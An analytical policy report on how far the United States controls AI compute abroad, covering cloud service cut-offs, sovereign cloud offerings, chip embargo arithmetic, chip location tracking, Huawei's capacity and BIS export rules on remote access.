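On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an institution. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reported that American companies had six months to wind down their business with the court. But the Treasury issued four licences with the sanctions, and one covers information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).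 Under that licence, American firms may keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software with no end date, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, as summarised by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026).

A month later Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), from Finland, still described the sanctions as a serious obstacle to the court's use of Microsoft services. The licence suggests that the legal obstacle is smaller, although companies may avoid a sanctioned customer even when they have permission. The State Department explained that it often grants exemptions that serve American economic and security interests. The US government could have ordered the whole industry to abandon the court but decided not to. It can also withdraw the licence, and neither Microsoft nor the Dutch government could stop it.

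### Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara, and within days the company lost its Microsoft services, including Outlook and Teams.

Microsoft seems to have made this decision itself. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered it. Under an EU asset freeze, nobody subject to EU law may provide "economic resources" to a listed company, and under the European Commission's guidance, services can count as such resources. The rule also binds European subsidiaries of American companies. Christakis infers that European staff or systems helped serve Nayara, and that suspending everything was therefore the safest course until lawyers worked out what was allowed.

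Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. The Indian government said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. Just before a hearing, Microsoft restored all services. It did not deny the suspension, and said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. If the EU gave Microsoft a licence or some other assurance, nobody has published it.

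An Indian company lost Microsoft's services because of European law, with no visible involvement by the US government. This is evidence against the idea that Washington alone controls what American firms do abroad. The case also gives some support to the view that countries receiving the service have real authority. Microsoft does a lot of business in India and had to answer to a court there, and the lawsuit probably helped restore the services. A country with a small market might have waited much longer.

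Companies are often this cautious. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would end its services in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, then restored them a few weeks later after getting a licence. In 2022 Britain and the United States sanctioned the Russian parent of the Amsterdam Trade Bank. Other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its technology suppliers said they could no longer support it. The bank went bankrupt while still solvent, although the EU had not sanctioned it. Companies decide how broadly to read the law and how fast to act on it, but they use this discretion to avoid trouble with governments rather than to pursue an agenda of their own.

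### An Israeli military intelligence unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the best evidence for the view that cloud companies hold power of their own. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. In September Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

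Smith cited Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and mentioned no government order. Complaints from employees, shareholders and members of the public had put pressure on the company. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and continued its other work for the Israeli government.

Microsoft learned what its customer was doing from the Guardian's reporting, not from its own monitoring. It refuses to look at customers' content in such investigations, so it examined its own financial records, emails and internal documents. Smith thanked the Guardian because its reports drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not get. Some of the storage was in the Netherlands. The Dutch state had legal authority over the building but apparently did nothing, since Microsoft's account mentions no Dutch authorities.

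The cut-off also had limited effect. The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, according to press reports cited in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. One company can refuse only its own services, and a customer with money can usually find another provider. A sanctions order from Washington, by contrast, binds all American providers. Cloud companies would have much more power over their customers if they acted together. Nvidia is in a stronger position, since a customer it turns away has few good alternatives.

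### What sovereign clouds change

In the spring and summer of 2025, the large American providers all announced new or expanded "sovereign cloud" products for Europe, with extra protection against foreign access or a foreign shutdown. Christakis describes the offers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the case that European providers make for themselves.

| What changes | Example | What the customer gains | What it leaves in place |
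|---|---|---|---|
| Local staff | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, with EU-resident staff | Fewer people outside the EU can reach the systems | An American parent company under American law |
| Local encryption keys | Microsoft's external key management; Google's client-side encryption | The provider can hand over only files that it cannot read | The provider can still end the service |
| Disconnected systems | Microsoft 365 Local; Google's air-gapped cloud | Work continues if the link to the provider fails | Need for software updates, security fixes and new hardware |
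| Local operator | Google's cloud through S3NS, a company of the French group Thales | A French company runs the service | Google's software |
| Local ownership | OVHcloud, a French provider | No American parent | American chips and the fear of American sanctions |

Local staff help protect against informal pressure and unauthorised access, but an American parent company must still answer to American courts and the Treasury. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's contracts commit it to supporting its customers and that it would defend government customers in American courts. A legal challenge could delay an order for months, which matters in an emergency, but a company that loses still has to obey.

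Local encryption keys protect stored files well against CLOUD Act demands. They protect less when the customer runs AI, because a model normally has to process a question in readable form to answer it. Some newer chips can shield data from the operator during processing, but the customer then relies on the chip's designer, which is usually American.

Disconnected systems offer the most protection against a cut-off. Milward said that Azure Local could run certain types of work without a connection for some time. Microsoft also offered to keep a copy of its source code in a vault in Switzerland. NL Times reported that one Dutch critic, Baauw, saw no use in this for a customer, and Bert Hubert, a software expert, said that Microsoft had acted against the ICC only weeks after promising that such things would never happen. The code would let someone else maintain the software in the long run,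 but they would need their own engineers and machines.

Christakis supports more European autonomy but thinks complete separation would be a mistake. Each country would pay to duplicate the same systems, and isolated networks would get security fixes more slowly while still needing updates, certificates and equipment from abroad.

None of the sovereign cloud products changes who makes the chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information. A European company that owned the building, employed the staff and held the encryption keys would still need a licence from Washington, or at least its tolerance, to buy the next generation of chips. Switching to other chips would also mean rewriting software made for CUDA. Sovereign clouds therefore reduce the control of the cloud operator's home government but leave that of the chip supplier's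 government almost unchanged. They protect existing systems fairly well but hardly protect a customer's ability to expand.

### How far Europe can reduce its dependence

Milward gave the MPs a calmer answer. "The infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels," he said, adding that the United States has every interest in continuing to sell one of its greatest exports. He is right that the buildings would stay, and his argument is a good reason to doubt that Washington would ever cut off a whole allied country. It is less reassuring for individual customers, since Khan lost his account without any data centre being moved. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked who could rule out the White House one day suspending cloud services as it now imposes tariffs.

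GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes a recent case involving a model instead of a data centre. The US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, and Anthropic then withdrew Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, from the public. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but the company said it had to suspend access for everyone, including Americans, "to ensure compliance". The withdrawal was temporary, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of Fable for general use. A European-owned data centre would not have helped European users in the meantime, because they had no copy of the model to run on it.

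European governments could respond by building more of their own compute. The EU is paying for shared supercomputers and "AI Factories" that European researchers and companies can use. GlobalCapital argues that energy prices, a lack of space and difficulty raising private money make it hard for Europe to build on the American scale. Europe relies heavily on bank loans, and banks will lend only so much for data centres, whereas American developers can also sell bonds backed by the income from their sites. The EU and Britain are reforming their rules on such bonds, but this will take time.

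Public budgets are small compared with industry spending. India, which Ereli puts in the same group as the EU and Britain, has a $1.25 billion programme for national AI compute. That is about what Tencent agreed to pay to use 15,000 chips in Japan. A government with that much money can run a useful national service, with models for its own languages and public sector, but it can't replace the American providers. Most of what it spends on chips will go to an American company.

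## Does offshore compute depend on its supplier as offshore dollars depend on New York?

Offshore compute resembles offshore dollars least when the customer already owns the chips. A country that has bought American AI chips keeps them whatever Washington decides, whereas a London bank with dollar deposits still depends on New York, where its payments to customers of other banks will probably clear. The comparison works better for chips the customer will want in two years, and better still for services that an American company runs remotely.

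Compute meets the main conditions behind American power over offshore dollars very unevenly.

| Condition | Offshore dollars | Chips already installed | New chips | Cloud services run remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central point | New York clearing banks, SWIFT | None | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | The provider's control plane |
| How often users return | With almost every payment between banks | Only for repairs and updates | Every few years, or whenever they expand | All the time |
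| Substitutes | Few, and awkward | Not needed | Few outside American firms | Several providers, the largest of them American |
| Can the United States act there? | Yes, directly | Only through the operator or the host state | Yes, through export licences | Yes, if the provider is American |

New chips depend on even fewer suppliers than dollar clearing does. But TSMC and ASML are foreign, so Washington has to work through its export rules and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments, whereas it can give orders directly to a New York bank. Nvidia is American, so it is easier to command. Customers who leave it also tend to switch to another American supplier, because Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips that Nvidia doesn't.

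Chips have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's unlimited lending in a panic, though, because factory capacity is limited. The US government can move one customer up the queue only by moving another down. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A supplier with that policy would have little to spare for allies during a shortage.

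### What a data centre keeps needing

An offshore data center that can't buy replacement chips loses capacity as its chips fail. The loss is slow, because the operator can reuse working parts from broken servers. A customer who expects supply trouble can also order spares with the original chips, whereas a bank can't stockpile dollar clearing.

Offshore sites also need continuing software updates from Nvidia, including drivers, security fixes and new versions of its CUDA programming interface. A site that stopped receiving them could keep running the versions it had, but over time it would become easier to hack, and some newer models would not run on it without extra engineering. Files are much easier to smuggle than servers, so some updates would still reach sites that had been cut off.

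Customers of remotely managed services depend on the supplier far more. The provider's control plane approves each login and starts each machine, so the customer needs the provider's consent many times a day. Nayara Energy, the Indian refiner, lost its email within days of the EU's sanctions, although nobody had touched its offices or computers. This dependence is the closest thing in AI to dollar clearing, and it supports the Institute for Progress's advice to favor exporting cloud services over hardware, at least if the aim is control. It also gives customers who worry about a cut-off a good reason to insist on owning the machines.

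### How much a cut-off would cost

Suppose the United States stops all deliveries of chips to a country that has a share *s*₀ of the world's AI compute. Each year a fraction *f* of the country's chips fail and it can't replace them. Meanwhile the world's compute grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the country's share is

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀ × ((1 − *f*)/*g*)^*t*.

If 5% of the country's chips fail each year while the world's compute triples each year, the country's share of world compute after two years is about a tenth of what it was, since (0.95/3)² ≈ 0.10.

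Tripling is probably a little too fast for today. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. The formula needs growth in total compute, but once additions have grown at a steady rate for a few years, the total grows at nearly the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for *g*. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant.

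| Failures a year (*f*) | World growth a year (*g*) | Starting share left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Own chips still working after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 90% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 38% | 14% | 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 32% | 10% | 3% | 64% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 63% | 40% | 25% | 90% |

At current growth, the country loses half its share in just under nine months. The chip failure rate is an assumption, but it has little effect. Even if no chips failed, the share would fall to 16% of its original level after two years, because almost all of the loss comes from other buyers' purchases. American leverage of this kind therefore depends on the AI boom. If the world's compute grew by only 50% a year, a country would still have 40% of its original share after a two-year dispute.

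A country with 1% of Stanford HAI's world total, for example, would have about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Two years after the cut-off, its share would be about 0.14%, but it would still have about 154,000 working H100-equivalents. It could serve almost as many users as before with its existing models, adapt those models to new tasks, and train new ones of moderate size.

A site under embargo could even improve, because developers such as Moonshot publish the weights of strong models, and the site can download next year's model and run it on this year's chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of competition in AI technology by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, similarly notes that nobody can revoke access to open-weight models and that users can run them on machines they control. A bank that lost access to dollar clearing would get no such help from outside.

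The loss is much more serious for a developer that wants to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a site that held the record when its chip supply was cut off would have less than a fifth of the record holder's power two years later. So a chip embargo would hurt a country that wants to compete at the frontier much more than one that just wants working AI services. It would hardly affect a government or company that already had a dangerous model and wanted to keep using it.

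All these figures depend on the embargo holding. Smuggling would weaken it, and so would renting compute elsewhere, which the United States has only just begun to restrict.

### Finding out where a chip is

The US Treasury learned much of what it knew about foreign payments from records that banks and SWIFT already kept. Nobody keeps comparable records of where chips are once a customer has them. BIS relies on paperwork, inspections and tips, which often fail. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

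Location verification would create the regular contact that is missing. The usual design has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a landmark server in Singapore that fast. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the landmark.

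CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compared such checks with video inspections, inventory tools and other methods. It concluded that the best option was a central system of such checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, at a cost that would be "feasible but non-trivial". It also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that the policy debate has mostly ignored. One difficulty is that a chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or unplugged, and someone has to go and look.

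CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

A system is already in use, but Nvidia runs it. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool so that they could show BIS where their chips were. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed, one such neocloud.

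Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, they would amount to less than half of what smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The requirement also depends on new sales, since a neocloud that needs no more chips can ignore Nvidia. Huang conceded to the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Congress may make checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its sponsors argued that it would carry out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the Act with two other bills that senators expected to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker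 whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, apparently the same ones. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have good prospects, but as of 5 December they were not law.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee passed is fairly loose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it as giving the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce can choose the mechanism, and could require periodic audits at the customer's site instead of location checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a smuggler who knows when an inspector will come can move the evidence, or bring the chips back for the day. The objection is sensible, although Commerce could choose surprise inspections.

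### The argument over tracking

Chip companies first said that checks might not work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three weeks later Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers, which largely settles whether checks are feasible. It is less clear how hard it would be for a determined smuggler to defeat the tool.

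Users have more reason to object, because companies don't want a foreign government to know what they do with their machines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location checks protect privacy and allow no government surveillance. That seems right for the basic method, because a ping shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. For the same reason, the method adds very little to supervision. BIS would learn that a cluster was still in Johor, but not whether a Chinese tenant was training a model on it.

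The group also argues on economic grounds that, without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports widely, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or allow exports and accept smuggling. With the checks, it argues, BIS could approve more sales. This is the best argument for the checks for a customer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, who would accept some monitoring in exchange for easier licences.

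A remote limit on use would go much further. In one common design, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid electronic licence, which the manufacturer renews every few months. If the manufacturer refused to renew it, the chip would slow down or stop. This would remove the main difference between compute and dollars, because the owner would regularly need the supplier's renewal to keep the compute it already had. In the cut-off calculation, *f* would rise from a few per cent to 100% at the next renewal.

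No law imposes such a limit. The duty that Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act is to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify identity and location. Nvidia has strongly opposed remote shutdown. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building "kill switches" into chips would be a gift to hackers. An attacker who stole the licensing keys could disable hospitals and power companies in many countries at once, including the United States.

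The Chinese government had raised a different objection a few days earlier, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. The regulator may have wanted mainly to discourage Chinese companies from buying American chips, but other buyers would surely have the same concern about a chip that really had such functions. A remote limit would give the supplying state more control over each chip but probably reduce the number it could sell to cautious governments.

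### Huawei as an alternative

For customers who refuse American terms, the only large alternative supplier is Huawei. One of its biggest AI data centres is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

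Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to the 141,000 that Epoch AI projects for early 2028. But this would multiply its compute by about 1.7 over some fifteen months, while the world's compute would roughly triple at current rates. Huawei's newer chips do not close the gap either. Epoch AI expects Ascend 950 chips in the next building and estimates that each will do about half the work of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. These projections cover only the construction that Epoch AI could identify, and an unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

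The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Chinese factories can't yet make much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

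- In 2026, 73 × 3 ≈ 220, so Huawei produces about half of one per cent as much compute as Nvidia.
- In 2028, 11 × 9 ≈ 100, so it produces about one per cent as much.

Smuggled memory would make little difference. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, similarly finds that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's.

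Some of the evidence from Chinese developers points the other way. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It said the chips were already serving real users at large scale. According to DeepSeek's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the typical wait for the first word of an answer was 0.28 seconds for prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens. The model then wrote about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

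Each chip processed almost 930,000 input tokens a second, but DeepSeek had saved the results for 97% of them from earlier requests. Excluding those, each chip processed about 26,000 a second. Still, the system works for paying customers, which matters more for judging Huawei than a laboratory test would.

Running a model is easier than training one because the work splits into many small jobs that don't require tens of thousands of chips to work in step. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim that needs testing. If it is true, Chinese chips can be used for large-scale training, at least by a company that can get 50,000 of them.

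Huawei's chips are good enough for much of what customers want, but Huawei can't make enough of them even for China's own developers. Governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf still have no real substitute for American chips, and the American threat to withhold new ones remains credible.

### Does leverage wear out with use?

Each time the United States cuts somebody off, other customers learn that it could happen to them. Critics of sanctions have long made this argument about the dollar, but there is little sign so far that users have left it in large numbers. The evidence is stronger for AI, though it differs a lot between services and chips.

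Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic's suspension of Fable caused a backlash from industry and from middle powers, which saw a threat to their technological sovereignty. It describes companies sending their hardest tasks to the best American models and routine ones to cheap open-weight models, while keeping confidential work on their own machines.

Fear of a cut-off explains only part of this. The companies also complained about the price of the best models and worried about their intellectual property. They might well have moved routine work to cheaper models even without the shutdown.

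A company that moves its work from an American service to its own computers usually still buys American chips. While the company used the service, the US government could stop its work within hours by cutting off access. After the move, the government can only block sales of more chips, which takes a year or two to hurt the company and never stops its work entirely. Washington therefore loses its quickest form of control first, because customers can leave an American service without finding a rival to Nvidia.

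American restrictions helped create an alternative to American chips in China. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei needed a leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek could not buy enough compute for its models. DeepSeek's engineers have since written and published much of the software that makes Huawei's chips useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

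Each piece of good software for Huawei's Ascend chips weakens the hold that CUDA gives Nvidia, because it makes switching easier for the next company. Published code helps every Huawei customer at once, whereas factories take years to build.

Relaxing the controls might not reverse any of it, since Beijing was building its own chip industry anyway. CFR also estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Refusing to sell them denies China a great deal of compute now but helps Huawei later. Which matters more depends on how soon the most important AI systems arrive. If they arrive in the next two or three years, Huawei's progress will come too late to make much difference.

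The United States can try to keep China from getting the machines that make advanced chips, an advantage it lacks in finance, where it can't prevent other countries from keeping accounts in their own currencies. The MATCH Act, another bill meant for inclusion in the defence bill, is intended to do this. China can respond in kind. *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that other powers now have chokepoints of their own, and China had already used its hold on rare earths in 2025.

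Replacing the supplier also faces a different obstacle than replacing the dollar, where a rival payment system is easy to build but it is hard to get people to use it. The difficulty with rival AI chips is making enough of them. Chinese customers already want more than Huawei can produce, so fear of American power does less to speed up the change than it would in finance. The pace depends mainly on memory production and each chip's performance. In the long term, Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks circuits in layers, but Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip to use it until 2030.

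## How far US law reaches into data centres abroad

An Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre may never have been in the United States. TSMC may have made the chip in Taiwan, another company may have built it into a server somewhere in Asia, and a Singaporean operator may have bought the server from a distributor. American export law can still apply, because it covers goods as well as the companies that sell them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

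Under US export law, a change in who uses an item, or what for, counts as a transfer even if the item stays in the same country. A data-centre operator in Johor may therefore need a US licence to start serving a different kind of customer, even if its chips stay in the same rack.

### How a rule attaches to a foreign-made chip

BIS controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology or equipment. The version for AI chips, in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, applies to items that meet both a product test and a destination test. An item meets the product test if, roughly, it is powerful enough to be on the control list and US technology, software or equipment played a specified part in making it. The leading AI chips meet this test because almost every advanced chip factory uses US equipment. The destination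 test now covers the whole world. BIS kept that scope when it scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US claim of authority over chips abroad is unusual. Neither the territorial nor the nationality principle covers a chip that a Singaporean company owns and runs in Malaysia, except through the chip's possible effects on American security.

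Once a chip is covered, BIS has several ways to control what happens to it:

- It can attach conditions to a licence. For some chips going to China, for example, the buyer must check its own customers, and the licence application must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.
- It can require a licence because of who receives the chip, such as a company with a Chinese parent. This is an end-user control.
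- It can require a licence because of what the recipient will do with the chip, such as renting it to Chinese companies. This is an end-use control.
- It can put a company on the Entity List. Suppliers anywhere in the world then need a licence to send that company goods covered by American export rules.

End-use controls depend on what the supplier knows. Export law treats a supplier that is aware of a high probability of prohibited use as knowing about it, so a distributor can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS also expects it to ask who owns them.

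A blacklisted company can avoid the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary. BIS extended the restrictions to such subsidiaries in 2025 but suspended the extension after China retaliated. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

### From the 2023 control to the May 2026 guidance

BIS first closed the simplest route around its China controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, anyone sending advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence, wherever the company was located. Alibaba could no longer use a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur to buy chips it could not buy in China. But the control applied to the recipient of the chips, so a Singaporean company could still buy them and rent them to Alibaba.

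In January 2025, the Biden administration made the control part of a much larger scheme. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers and destinations. It would also have controlled model weights. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months.

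The Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether the 2023 control on Chinese-owned companies still applied.

On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the control still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. This left exporters who had assumed otherwise in a difficult position, and BIS pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. But "until further notice", it did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or repairing chips they already had.

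NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described the guidance as closing an opening that the administration had created a year earlier, and reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone through. The opening may have been narrower than the article suggested. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had already stated in January 2026 that BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A careful exporter would have concluded from this that a licence was still necessary.

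The January change was mainly meant to ease sales of certain chips to China itself. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For chips below 21,000 TPP that also met a limit on memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. The exporter had to show that the sale would not make American customers wait longer. It could send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it had shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment.

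As a result, a Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai with some chance of success, while its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would normally be refused the same chips. Neither part of the policy covered Chinese companies that rented chips from a foreign operator.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created two separate licence requirements, one based on a data centre's tenants and the other on its location. BIS filed it as an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comment period ends, and comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027.

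The tenant requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of the more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Hong Kong counts as part of China.

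The location requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sending advanced chips there now requires a licence regardless of who the tenants are, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

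The US treated these countries differently from the Gulf. Four months earlier, BIS (2026) had moved the UAE out of two less trusted country groups and into a favoured one. The November rule also restored older licence requirements for D:4, one of the groups the UAE had left.

In some simple cases, the two requirements and the 2023 control work out as follows.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
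| A Singaporean operator with no Chinese tenants buys chips for a site in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company with no Chinese tenants there sends chips to its own site in Malaysia | No, but the shipper must report | The US headquarters exemption |
| The American company sends chips to that site to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Yes | The tenant requirement has no exemption for American operators |
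| A Japanese operator buys 15,000 B200s for a site in Japan and rents them to a Chinese company | Yes | The tenant requirement applies worldwide |
| The Japanese operator rents only 300 H100s to Chinese companies | No | Below the threshold |
| A Chinese company's German subsidiary buys chips for itself | Yes, and BIS will normally refuse | The 2023 control |
| A Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | No | Nothing leaves the United States |

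The last case is a noticeable gap. If Chinese companies move their rentals to the United States, the US government will at least have more power to collect information about them, but the companies will still have the compute.

BIS also gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, "or face future export restrictions". It tightened the rules for chip factories accepting designs from companies in countries that now need licences, which should make it harder to get restricted chips made through a foreign design firm. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in American export rules.

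### What 12 million units amounts to

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, which makes 36,000. The threshold is therefore equal to

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

The larger rentals that prompted the rule are well above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about seven times the threshold if they are as fast as B200s.

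What a company could do below the threshold depends on how long it is willing to wait. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. If 760 of them ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is enough to adapt a strong open-weight model or train a small one, but not to train a model that competes with today's best.

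A company could try renting just under the threshold from many operators, though Tencent would need 45 separate sites to match its Japanese contract. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites connected well enough to train one model together would probably count as linked. A company can answer users' questions from unconnected sites, so the threshold should restrict training Chinese models more than running them.

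Operators have a similar option. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would be lawful and might keep some operators below the threshold without anyone losing access.

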